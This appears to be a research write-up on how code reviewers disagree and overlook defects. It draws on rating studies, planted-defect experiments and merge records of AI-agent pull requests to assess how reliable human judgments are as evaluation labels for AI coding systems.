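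Raters viewed one class at a time on a web page, without the code around it. They responded to five statements: the code is easy to read, its meaning is clear, it is complex, it should be split into smaller pieces, and overall it is maintainable. The four possible answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The researchers avoided formal definitions because they wanted the experts' own intuitions. Clear meaning, which they call understandability, correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.80), but the other three qualities correlated nearly as strongly (0.72 to 0.74 in absolute value).

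### How far the experts agreed

When two experts rated the same class, they differed by at least one point on at least one of the five statements in 73.4% of 2,872 pairs. The differences added up to more than five points (more than one point per statement on average) in 17.2% of pairs, and to more than ten points in 1.2%.

In one of these extreme cases, one expert strongly agreed that a class was maintainable and another strongly disagreed. The class had unclear variable names but good documentation, and it mixed simple methods with complex ones, so there was evidence for both ratings. In 24 cases, two experts gave identical answers to the four specific statements but different answers to the overall one. They had either weighed the same observations differently or considered something the statements left out.

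The paper gives no kappa or alpha between raters. *On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* (Schnappinger, 2023) instead compared individual experts with the consensus label, a single answer calculated from all the ratings of a class. *A Preliminary Study on Using Text- and Image-Based Machine Learning* (Schnappinger, Zachau and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for three of the specific qualities, and the table combines both sets of results. Neither study gives a figure for how closely experts matched the consensus on whether a class should be split up.

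| Quality | Classes | Average expert matches the consensus | Always giving the commonest answer would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 374 | 63% | 52% |
| Readability | 374 | 66% | 54% |
| Complexity | 374 | 70% | 59% |
| Overall maintainability | 519 | 70% | 53% |

The experts disagreed most about understandability, although it was also the quality most closely related to their overall judgment. The gap between understandability and readability is small.

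For overall maintainability, kappa between an individual expert's rating and the consensus was 0.53. Most ratings that differed from the consensus were only one step away. The mean squared error of 0.41 implies that at least 26% of ratings were one step away and at most 4% were further off.

These figures overstate how much the experts agreed with each other, because each expert's own rating helped determine the consensus. If every class had three raters and a simple majority set the label, a 70% match with the label would mean that two raters of the same class agreed only 40% to 55% of the time.

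A merge decision has two possible answers rather than four, which hides some of this disagreement. When Schnappinger reduced the scale to "maintainable" or "not maintainable", the average expert matched the consensus 88% of the time. But a rater who always answered "maintainable" would have matched it 78% of the time.

### How the ratings became one label

The researchers could not bring the raters together to discuss each class, so they calculated a consensus. They used the expectation-maximization algorithm, in a form that the statisticians Dawid and Skene had popularised with the example of several clinicians diagnosing the same patient. It estimates the right labels and the raters' reliability together:

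1. Give each rating a starting weight. The researchers discarded ratings that someone had completed far faster than average and reduced the weight of those that were somewhat fast. Self-contradictory ratings, such as one that called a class maintainable but also unreadable, unclear and highly complex, started at zero.
2. Take a weighted vote on each class to get a provisional probability for each of the four answers.
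3. Compare each rater's answers with these provisional results across all the classes they rated, and estimate how often they make each kind of error.
4. Recalculate the probabilities for each class, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results settle, then use the most probable answer as the label.

The algorithm's result can differ from a simple majority. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cleo, judge whether a class is maintainable. From their ratings of other classes, the algorithm estimates that Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 65% of the time. If Ana says the class is not maintainable and Ben and Cleo say it is, the result can still be "not maintainable".

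If the class is not maintainable, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116. If it is maintainable, the probability of the same three answers is 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. If both labels are equally likely at the start, the probability that the class is not maintainable is 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021), or about 85%, so the algorithm chooses Ana's label over that of the other two. If the algorithm took into account that 78% of classes are maintainable, this probability would fall to 61%, and it would still choose Ana's label.

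This is sensible if Ana is the better judge, but her 95% means only that she tended to agree with the consensus on other classes. The algorithm uses no outside evidence of her judgment, such as how much work later changes to the code required. The researchers chose not to use the raters' years of experience, partly because industry partners had told them that long experience does not guarantee reliable judgment.

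The final labels may be less certain than their probabilities suggest. On average, the algorithm gave the chosen label for overall maintainability a probability of 89%, and only one class had a label below 50%. Schnappinger warns that these values would have been different with another expert. They also depend on the assumptions that each class has one true label and that raters err independently. The estimates of rater reliability also rest on little data. With four possible answers, fully describing one rater's errors takes 12 numbers, and the average rater supplied only 28 ratings from which to estimate them.

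### Agreement on details but not on the decision

Reviewers can agree about particular features of code and still disagree about what to do with it. For *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability*, Mäntylä (2005) asked students to evaluate ten methods, or named blocks of code, from a small Java program for recording family trees. "Evolvability" here means how easy software is to develop further. In the first experiment, 46 students rated the extent of three common problems in each method and said whether they would refactor it, or restructure it without changing what it does. A year later, 36 other students answered only the refactoring question and explained their answers.

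Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly raters rank a set of items. W is 1 if all the raters rank the items identically, and with this many raters it would be close to 0 if they ranked them at random.

| Question | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Does the method have too many parameters (inputs)? | 0.82 |
| Is the method too long? | 0.78 |
| Is the method more concerned with another class than its own? | 0.24 |
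| Should it be refactored? (first experiment) | 0.35 |
| Should it be refactored? (second experiment) | 0.40 |

For comparison, Mäntylä calculated a W of 0.89 for five judges at a ski-jumping competition.

The question about refactoring is the closest of these to a merge decision, since both require judging whether code is acceptable as it stands. By this measure, a strict student and a lenient one agree perfectly if they rank the methods in the same order, so differences in strictness can't explain the low values. The students either had different preferences or answered inconsistently, and their explanations suggest that different preferences played some part. One student praised a method for its well-grouped code, while another complained that the same method was poorly grouped.

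The high agreement about parameters also depended on asking about them. In the second experiment, where nobody had mentioned the problem, hardly any students brought it up, even for methods that clearly had it. A list of criteria can therefore make reviewers agree about a fault that few would have raised themselves and that may have little effect on their decision.

The raters were students with a median of one year's work experience, and they rated only ten methods from one program. Mäntylä had also written some of the code badly on purpose, which probably made the obvious faults easier to agree on. But professionals do not seem to agree much more on broad questions of quality. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers with varied experience rated the readability and maintainability of code refactored by language models, and their agreement was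 only "fair-to-moderate".

Agreement can also vary between qualities when the raters and the material stay the same. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings to test language models as judges. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated 1,163 code summaries, with three people rating each summary. The summaries were short English descriptions of what a function does, so the ratings don't cover the code itself or patches to it.

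| Quality of the summary | Alpha, Java | Alpha, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of content | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Raters can check whether a summary covers what the function does by reading the function, but whether they find it concise depends more on how much detail they want. Their higher agreement on coverage is what we would expect if checkable questions produce more agreement, as they seem to for the correctness of patches.

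Written guidance may also have helped. Crupi and colleagues described what each score from 1 to 5 meant and attributed the fairly high agreement to these guidelines. In an older dataset of summaries, they had found an alpha of only about 0.2 for content adequacy. However, that dataset had 226 raters and summaries from much weaker systems, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference.

Agreement can be higher still when raters have a written standard to check against. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters examined 150 automated checks, each meant to enforce one of a software project's written rules. They agreed on 94% of the checks, with a kappa of 0.72, and almost always agreed on whether a check matched the sentence it came from. However, they judged the checks, not patches, and a project's written rules may not cover everything its maintainers care about.

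### An average expert and a particular project

The consensus labels for a set of patches may not match any single reviewer's judgments. Suppose Ana would accept patches 1 and 2, Ben 2 and 3, and Cleo 1 and 3. Each patch gets two of three votes, so the majority accepts all three, although each reviewer would reject one. A system that scored perfectly against the majority labels would therefore disagree with each reviewer on one patch.

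Weighting by reliability does not solve this problem. The algorithm can correct for a difference in strictness, such as Ben's tendency to answer one step lower than everyone else. But if Ben consistently dislikes helper functions and the others do not, the algorithm treats his answers as errors and gives him less weight, because it cannot distinguish a steady preference from carelessness.

Some evidence suggests that standards differ between organisations. Within one company, 9.9% of pairs in the maintainability dataset differed by more than five points, compared with 17.2% overall. Colleagues may have learned to value the same things, or may have known the same kind of software. Schnappinger and colleagues had too few ratings per class to tell, and they found no such difference for other groups of raters.

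The raters' relationship to the code may also matter. In *Subjective Evaluation of Software Evolvability Using Code Smells*, Mäntylä reports that ratings varied with whether the raters had written the code, their role in the organisation and how well they knew the software. Maintainers know their project's code and will have to keep working with a patch after they merge it, unlike a volunteer who sees one file on a web page.

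The experts' shared judgments may have rested on something fairly simple, such as the length of the code. In *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction*, Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues (2023) predicted the labels of the 304 open-source classes from their length alone. Their predictions matched the consensus 68% or 73% of the time, depending on how they divided the data, about as often as the average expert did on the full dataset. Long files are often harder to maintain, so this doesn't make the labels wrong, but it means a tool can reach "human-level" accuracy on them without recognising most of what an expert would notice.

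Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024) report in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* that a commercial tool from CodeScene, where two of them work, outperforms the average human expert. The same caution applies to this result, because matching the experts' consensus more often than individual experts do doesn't show that the tool is better at judging what a project needs.

To account for team preferences and disagreement, Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the single label with a score from 0 (highly maintainable) to 3 (poorly maintainable), averaged over the published probabilities. The scores recovered little of the disagreement. They differed from the single labels by only 0.08 points on average, because the algorithm had already turned divided votes into probabilities that strongly favored one label. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, two of three raters called the class maintainable, but the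 algorithm gave that answer a probability of only 15%. Averaging the raw votes would also hide disagreement, since a score of 1.5 could mean that everyone found the class middling or that half the raters found it highly maintainable and half found it poorly maintainable. An evaluator who wants to know what a particular maintainer would accept needs the individual ratings and the raters' names.

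## Different reviewers finding different defects

Two reviewers with the same standard will give opposite verdicts on a patch if only one of them notices what is wrong with it. This explains many of the split votes in OpenStack and Qt, and 15 of the 34 disputed patches in Shi and colleagues' study of shared rubrics. To measure how often reviewers miss defects, researchers give many people the same code with known defects and count how many find each one.

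### Experiments with known defects

In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers each reviewed a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The researchers concluded that manual review could be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability, according to *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022).

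Some defects are much easier to find than others. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a patch of about 140 lines without knowing that the study was about security. One version was open to SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability, because it pasted a user's input straight into a database query, where an attacker could add commands. The other let employees buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money for them. Both versions failed to check input, but 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity.

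Whether reviewers find a defect can also depend on the order of the files. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a patch of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. One was a boundary error that denied level 2 customers a discount the documentation promised to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" statement that made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK. The researchers randomly chose which defect came first.

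| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers can recognise this defect as a familiar pattern, but have to compare the code closely with its documentation to find the boundary error. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 77 of the 106 said the file's position had not affected whether they found the boundary error, so reviewers may not be able to tell an evaluator what influenced them.

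Thirty participants found neither defect, 50 found exactly one and 26 found both. The 50 were almost evenly divided between the two defects. Two participants picked at random have only a 24% chance of having found the same set of defects.

If either defect is reason enough to reject the patch, 76 participants would have had grounds to reject it and 30 would not. Among the 76, about 22% of pairs would have had no defect in common. Two reviewers can therefore reject the same patch for entirely different reasons, and an evaluator who records only their verdicts won't know.

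Participants who found one defect were hardly more likely than the rest to find the other. If finding one were unrelated to finding the other, we would expect about 25 people to find both, and 26 did. This suggests that the misses didn't come from a few careless people whom an evaluator could screen out. Years of experience with Java, code review or professional development made no significant difference either. Two defects are too few to rule out differences in general ability, but these results give little reason to think that one carefully chosen expert would be enough.

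### What reviewers are looking for

In their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues varied the instructions. They asked 150 participants to review a 160-line patch for registering users on a website. The patch had two vulnerabilities: an error message that wrote users' private data to a log, and the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm, to protect passwords.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the data leak | Found the use of MD5 |
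|---|---|---|---|
| Review the patch | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the patch | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling participants to look for security problems made a large difference, and giving them a checklist as well made no significant further difference. More than half of the participants who had a short checklist covering the leak still missed it.

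Among participants without a security instruction, the most common reason for missing the data leak was that they were concentrating on something other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The most common reason for missing the use of MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience. An evaluator who simply asks whether a patch is good enough to merge gives much the same instruction as the one in the first row of the table. The evaluator may learn little about security from the reviewers' answers, even if they would all reject a patch with a known vulnerability.

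### How many reviewers it takes

Let *p* be the probability that one reviewer finds a particular defect. The probability that this reviewer misses it is 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability that at least one finds it is

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 0.3, eight reviewers have a 94% chance of finding the defect and nine have a 96% chance, so it takes nine to reach 95%. In general, the number of reviewers needed for a 95% chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. The next table applies this formula to the detection rates from the three experiments by Braz, Fregnan and their colleagues.

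| Defect | Detection rate | Reviewers needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 3 |
| Boundary error, in the first file | 61% | 4 |
| Data leak, with a security instruction | 46% | 5 |
| Boundary error, in the last file | 36% | 7 |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | 13 |
| Data leak, without a security instruction | 3% | 98 |

The last figure is very rough because only one of 33 reviewers succeeded. Still, changing the instructions could clearly do more than adding several reviewers.

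These numbers are for finding one defect. If a patch has five unrelated defects and *p* is 0.3 for each, one reviewer has about a 1 in 400 chance of finding all five, while nine reviewers have an 81% chance of finding them all between them.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms, and the same formula applies. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a particular mistaken objection, the chance that at least one of nine does so is 37%. An evaluator who pools comments therefore needs someone to check them, rather than rejecting every patch that draws an objection.

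### Shared blind spots

The formula overestimates coverage if we use an average detection rate for defects that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the defects are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each easy defect and no chance of finding a hard one. The average detection rate is 30%, so the formula predicts that nine reviewers will find 96% of the defects. They will find almost all of the easy defects and none of the hard ones, or about 50% of the total, and adding more reviewers will not raise coverage above 50%.

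At least one reviewer found each defect in these experiments, but many missed the unchecked quantity even on a second look. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the patch contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity then found it, compared with 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection. Participants who still hadn't found the unchecked quantity gave several reasons, and eight of them had mistaken an ordinary bug in the patch for the vulnerability.

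Reviewers on real projects also seem to miss some types of defect more than others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared two groups of reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The first group was 516 reviews in which reviewers had caught a security defect. The second was 374 reviews in which someone had approved code with a security defect, which the researchers found by tracing back 239 defects that had escaped review. The table gives the counts for seven of the study's 15 types of defect.

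| Type of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (operations that interfere when they run at once) | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Improper control of access | 8 | 58 |
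| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function from a few lines, but may have to follow memory through much more of the code to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

The researchers searched review comments for security terms to find the 516 security defects that reviewers caught, and searched the project's bug tracker to find the 374 that reviewers missed. Because they collected the two groups separately, we can't conclude that reviewers catch 58% of security defects (516 of 890). Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered.

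The search may also exaggerate some of the differences between types. Its keywords included "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, such as "strcpy", so it was well suited to finding comments about those problems. A dangerous function that reviewers miss might also never cause a reported security bug. But the contrast is large, and reviewers' poor record on input checking is consistent with the low detection rate for the unchecked quantity.

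The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a Chromium OS review caught the defect, after adjustment for other features of the review. If reviewers worked independently, more of them should have helped. Reviewers may share blind spots, the project may assign more reviewers to difficult patches, or people may read less carefully when a colleague is also reviewing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

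Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss defects, perhaps because they were tired or had less time for each review. But reviewers who had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file were more likely to catch them. This is some reason to prefer a project's own maintainers to equally experienced outsiders, although members of a panel from one project may miss the same kinds of defects.

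Evaluators can remove some causes of shared misses. GitHub and Gerrit list files alphabetically, so everyone who follows that order gets to the same files last. Evaluators could give reviewers different orders. If half the reviewers had seen the boundary error first and half last, five would have been enough for 95% coverage, compared with seven if all had seen it last. Evaluators could also ask some reviewers to concentrate on security and others on design. Neither measure helps with a defect that no reviewer would recognise.

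### Missing a defect or deciding it doesn't matter

A reviewer who doesn't mention a defect may have overlooked it, or may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth raising. An evaluator needs to know which happened. Approving code with an overlooked defect is a mistake even by the reviewer's own standard, whereas approving it after judging the defect harmless is evidence of what that standard is.

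There is some evidence that reviewers differ in what they consider a problem or their responsibility. In the 2021 experiment, three of the participants who reported the SQL injection only after the warning said they had noticed it the first time but weren't confident that it was a problem. In the 2022 experiment, three participants without a security instruction said that detecting the use of MD5 was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. In Le and colleagues' study of patch correctness, one developer stood by a minority verdict because of a small difference that others might ignore.

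Only a few people gave these explanations, which may not be reliable. Someone who has just learned that they missed a vulnerability might prefer to say they had doubts about it. At the end of both security experiments, the researchers showed participants the vulnerabilities and asked whether and why they had missed them, but not whether the vulnerabilities should block a merge.

If Ben accepts a patch and Ana finds a defect he didn't mention, the evaluator can find out why by showing Ben the defect and asking for his verdict again. If he now rejects the patch, he had probably missed the defect or underestimated it. If he still accepts it, he and Ana have different standards. Ben may feel pressure to change his mind, so the evaluator should also show him a few mistaken objections and see whether he rejects them.

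Asking Ben to review the same patch twice would not show whether his verdict reflects taste or a lack of knowledge. If he doesn't know that MD5 is insecure, he will accept the patch both times, just as he would if it were a matter of taste.

Reviewers who notice the same defect may still describe it differently. For *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues), two researchers independently classified 71 bugs from OpenStack's Nova and the search engine Elasticsearch, using nine types such as security, performance and configuration. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.62 on the type of bug and 0.53 on the topics that reviewers had discussed in their comments. Both are below 0.667, the study's threshold for acceptable agreement. Alpha was 0.98 on whether a change had added or modified tests, a question that requires little interpretation.

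Schulte and colleagues found that most disagreements came from describing related things from different viewpoints. One researcher might say a comment was about a solution's design, while the other said it was about the intended use. Neither was necessarily wrong. But if one reviewer calls a defect a performance problem and another a security problem, they may well give it different weight.

People can agree on types of defect when the categories are narrower. In the Chromium OS study, a second researcher relabelled 200 security defects without seeing the first set of labels, and 194 fell into the same group both times. The researchers worked from a detailed public catalogue of security weaknesses.

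Neither result measures whether reviewers agree on how important a defect is. Schulte and colleagues took each bug's severity from the project's own records, so they had no second rating to compare it with. Low agreement on defect types makes it plausible that reviewers also disagree about importance, but we can't infer from it how often they do.

### When one reviewer's comments become the full list

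Some evaluations could treat a single reviewer's comments as a complete list of a patch's defects. In the file-position experiment, 26 of the 106 participants found all of the planted defects and 30 found none. On average, participants found 48% of them.

This is a particular problem for testing AI systems that review code. Suppose a system reports both planted defects and nothing else. If we score it against the list of one randomly chosen participant, on average only 48% of its comments will count as correct, even though both are. A system that overlooks the same defects as the human reviewer will score better than one that finds more. So when a system reports something that is not on the list, someone has to check whether it is a real defect before counting it as a false alarm.

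An AI system can revise its patch to address every review comment, and the patch may still have defects that the reviewer missed. A rubric based on one maintainer's review will also leave out whatever that maintainer overlooked, including faults that should have blocked the merge.

If two reviewers list defects independently, evaluators can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose Ana finds six defects, Ben finds five, and three are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's defects. If he is equally likely to find any defect, his five are about half of the total, so there are about ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots, because the defects they both tend to miss appear on neither list.

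An incomplete list of defects can affect some AI systems' results more than others. Suppose two systems each write 100 patches, and 40 of each system's patches have one serious defect. The first system's defects are as easy to find as the SQL injection, and the second system's are as hard to find as the unchecked quantity. One reviewer per patch would find about 26 of the first system's defects and 8 of the second's. The first system would appear to have 74 acceptable patches and the second 92, when both have 60. Collecting more patches would make these figures more precise but would not correct the error.

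## Recorded merge decisions on AI pull requests

Hiring reviewers is expensive, and a single reviewer misses many defects. Evaluators could instead look up whether projects merged the patches that AI systems submitted. These merge decisions are plentiful, cost nothing extra, and often come from people who have to maintain the code. One source is AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests opened by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDev grew from 932,791 pull requests at its 2026 conference release to 2.7 million in its fourth version.

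The drawback is that a merge record gives the outcome without showing whether anyone judged the code.

### Who merges the patch

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, 33,596 by AI agents and 6,618 by humans. It described each one with 64 features in six families: the size of the change and its commits, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues, and reviews and discussion. It then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of a merge from these features, with separate models for human and AI pull requests and for each agent.

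The study measured how much each family of variables mattered by removing it from the model and recording the loss of explanatory power. The submitter's attributes accounted for 69% of the total for human pull requests and 76% for AI ones. Reviews and discussion came second, with 7% and 5%.

The submitter feature that stands out is whether the submitter also handled the merge, so this is not clear evidence that reviewers judge the author rather than the code. Submitters merged 58% of the successful human pull requests themselves, and 78% of the successful AI ones. When the submitter handled the merge, the odds of a merge were about 219 times higher for human pull requests and 5,419 times higher for AI ones.

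Part of this association probably arises because Yoshioka and colleagues count pull requests that are still open as unmerged. Nobody has merged or closed those yet, so they can't count as handled by their submitter. The result for AI also mostly reflects Codex, which wrote about 65% of the AI pull requests. The size of the change and its commits mattered most for Copilot, while reviews and discussion mattered most for Devin, another coding agent.

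When a developer merges a patch they asked an agent to write, the merge is a poor substitute for an independent review, because the same person chose the task, instructed the agent and accepted the result. The developer may still have read the patch carefully before merging it.

Many AI pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no review on 61% of the same 33,596 AI pull requests, and only AI reviewers on 59% of the rest. By its counts, a human reviewed about 16% of the full set.

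AI authorship does not explain this, since in repositories with both kinds of pull request, humans reviewed 30% of the AI ones and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on AI pull requests in these repositories were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human pull requests.

Pooled figures like these can also reflect a few very active repositories. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated the rate of merging without review separately for each project and found that the median project merges almost nothing without review, whether AI or a human wrote it. Among projects that do skip reviews, the rate for AI pull requests was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring and 25% for bug fixes. For human pull requests, it was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. These projects seem to merge low-risk AI changes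 without review and focus their reviews on the rest, so a high merge rate may partly reflect easy work.

Some merges are too fast for a careful review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 324 AI and 83 human pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the AI ones and 65% of the human ones, but the median time to merge was about two minutes for AI and more than two and a half hours for humans. The developers may have tested the AI patches and decided to accept them before opening the pull requests, in which case the record doesn't include that review.

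### What reviewers say about AI-written patches

When someone other than the submitter does review a patch, their verdict may be affected by knowing that an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (both by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) report different parts of one survey of reviewers on this question, so they are not independent evidence. The 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

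In one part, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation, assuming it had passed all automated checks. They answered for eight types of change, first for human-written code and then for AI-generated code.

| Type of change | Likely to accept, human-written | Likely to accept, AI-generated | Respondents who rated AI lower | Respondents who rated AI higher |
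|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% | 40% | 10% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% | 50% | 14% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% | 34% | 16% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% | 61% | 9% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% | 54% | 10% |
| Concurrency (operations that run at once) | 12% | 11% | 49% | 6% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% | 40% | 8% |

The gap was widest for refactoring, perhaps because the tests may not cover all the behaviour that should stay the same. For concurrency, the share willing to accept the change hardly differed between the AI and human versions, but only because few respondents would accept even a human's change without an explanation. Nearly half still rated the AI version lower.

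Rahman and colleagues call these gaps upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Respondents always saw the human version of the question first, which could encourage them to contrast the two, and the AI version emphasized the need for a human explanation more strongly.

The other paper reports how much respondents trusted a change to be correct before inspecting it. About 65% trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, 24% trusted both equally and 11% trusted AI ones more. If respondents couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 44% would block approval of AI code until someone resolved it, compared with 19% for human code.

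These are stated judgments, and practice may differ. Respondents were most wary of AI refactoring, yet the projects that skip reviews skipped them more often for AI refactoring than for AI bug fixes. This is a reason not to convert the survey percentages into expected merge rates, although the two findings don't directly contradict each other because the respondents and those projects are different groups.

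Projects rarely give AI authorship as a reason for rejection. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) assigned only 0.2% of the AI pull requests to its category for lack of confidence in AI-generated code. However, reviewers who distrust AI code may give another reason for rejecting it, or no reason at all.

### Bias or missing accountability

The penalty may be a bias unrelated to the code. For example, a reviewer might accept a patch from a colleague but reject the same patch from an AI agent. For an evaluator who wants to know whether the patch is correct, or good code by general standards, this penalty is an error, and averaging over more reviewers won't remove it if most of them share it.

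It may also be a reasonable response to missing information. Ana's colleague can explain the patch and will help if it breaks next month, while the person who submitted the agent's patch may not understand it. Ana would then have to check more now and do more maintenance later. If the question is whether her project would merge the patch, both of her verdicts can be right. But she is judging the whole contribution, including the person who submitted it, so her verdicts are weaker evidence about the AI system.

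The survey gives some support to the second reading. Respondents cited unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review more often for AI code (29%) than for human code (15%), but cited missing or weak tests about equally often (47% and 48%). They were also less willing to treat tests as sufficient evidence for AI code, and some said that AI-generated tests can be shallow. These reasons could still be justifications for a prejudice, because respondents were less willing to accept even AI-written cleanup and documentation, which is harder to explain by the risk of maintaining it.

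Experiments can test the effect of an authorship label separately from the effect of the code itself. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change that included a proposed revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, although participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as written by a machine, in this case an automated repair tool that predated large language models.

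A label alone therefore seems to have little effect, but these experiments can't show what happens in real projects. Participants don't have to maintain the code they accept, so they have little reason to care who will be responsible for it.

Records from real projects show a larger difference, though the comparison is less controlled. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed configuration files for servers, networks and access permissions. It separated "disclosed" agents, which open pull requests from their own accounts or sign them, from "silent" agents, which leave traces only in the commits (the individual saved changes). For the same type of change in the same repository, projects were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge a disclosed agent's pull request than a human's. For most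 types of change, they accepted silent agents' pull requests at a rate similar to humans'.

Reviewer bias against visible AI authorship could explain this. But developers who submit an agent's work under their own names may also have checked it more carefully and be readier to answer for it, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, this is a problem for ranking AI systems by merge rate, because a system whose patches appear under developers' names could beat one that uses its own account even if their code were identical.

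### What hiding authorship removes

Evaluators can hide who wrote a patch, as METR did in its 2026 review. This should keep bias against AI from affecting the verdict, provided reviewers can't guess the author. Guessing may be difficult. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. But the study used short fragments, and a whole pull request offers more clues, such as the style of its description.

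Hiding authorship also removes information that maintainers normally use, including the submitter's track record, their knowledge of that part of the program and whether they will maintain the change. A blinded verdict is therefore better evidence about the code than about whether the project would accept the contribution.

Hiding AI authorship may also make judgments of correctness less accurate. Rahman and colleagues report that, in the same 2024 study, telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of their performance. Reviewers who don't know may be fairer but less careful. An evaluator could ask reviewers to check every patch as if it came from a stranger, which would encourage care without revealing which patches are AI-written.

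### Which patches enter the record

Merge records include only the patches that someone chose to submit. A developer may ask an agent for five attempts and open a pull request with the best one, so the merge rate reflects both the agent's performance and the developer's selection. AIDev also lacks repositories that prohibit AI pull requests, whose maintainers might have been the strictest reviewers. Peng and colleagues point out that the dataset's AI pull requests come from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), while its human pull requests come from repositories with at least 500.

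Differences between repositories can even reverse a comparison. Overall, projects in Barrak and colleagues' data merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of human ones, but within the same repository, they merged silent agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose one project merges 95% of human patches and 91% of AI patches, and a stricter project merges 65% and 61%. If humans submit half their patches to each project, their overall merge rate is 80%. If AI agents submit 90% of theirs to the lenient project and the rest to the stricter one, their overall rate is 88%, even though they do worse than humans at both projects.

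Barrak and colleagues found that automation bots had opened about a third of the pull requests that would otherwise have counted as human. These bots mostly make routine updates to the outside software a project uses, so including them would change what the human baseline measures.

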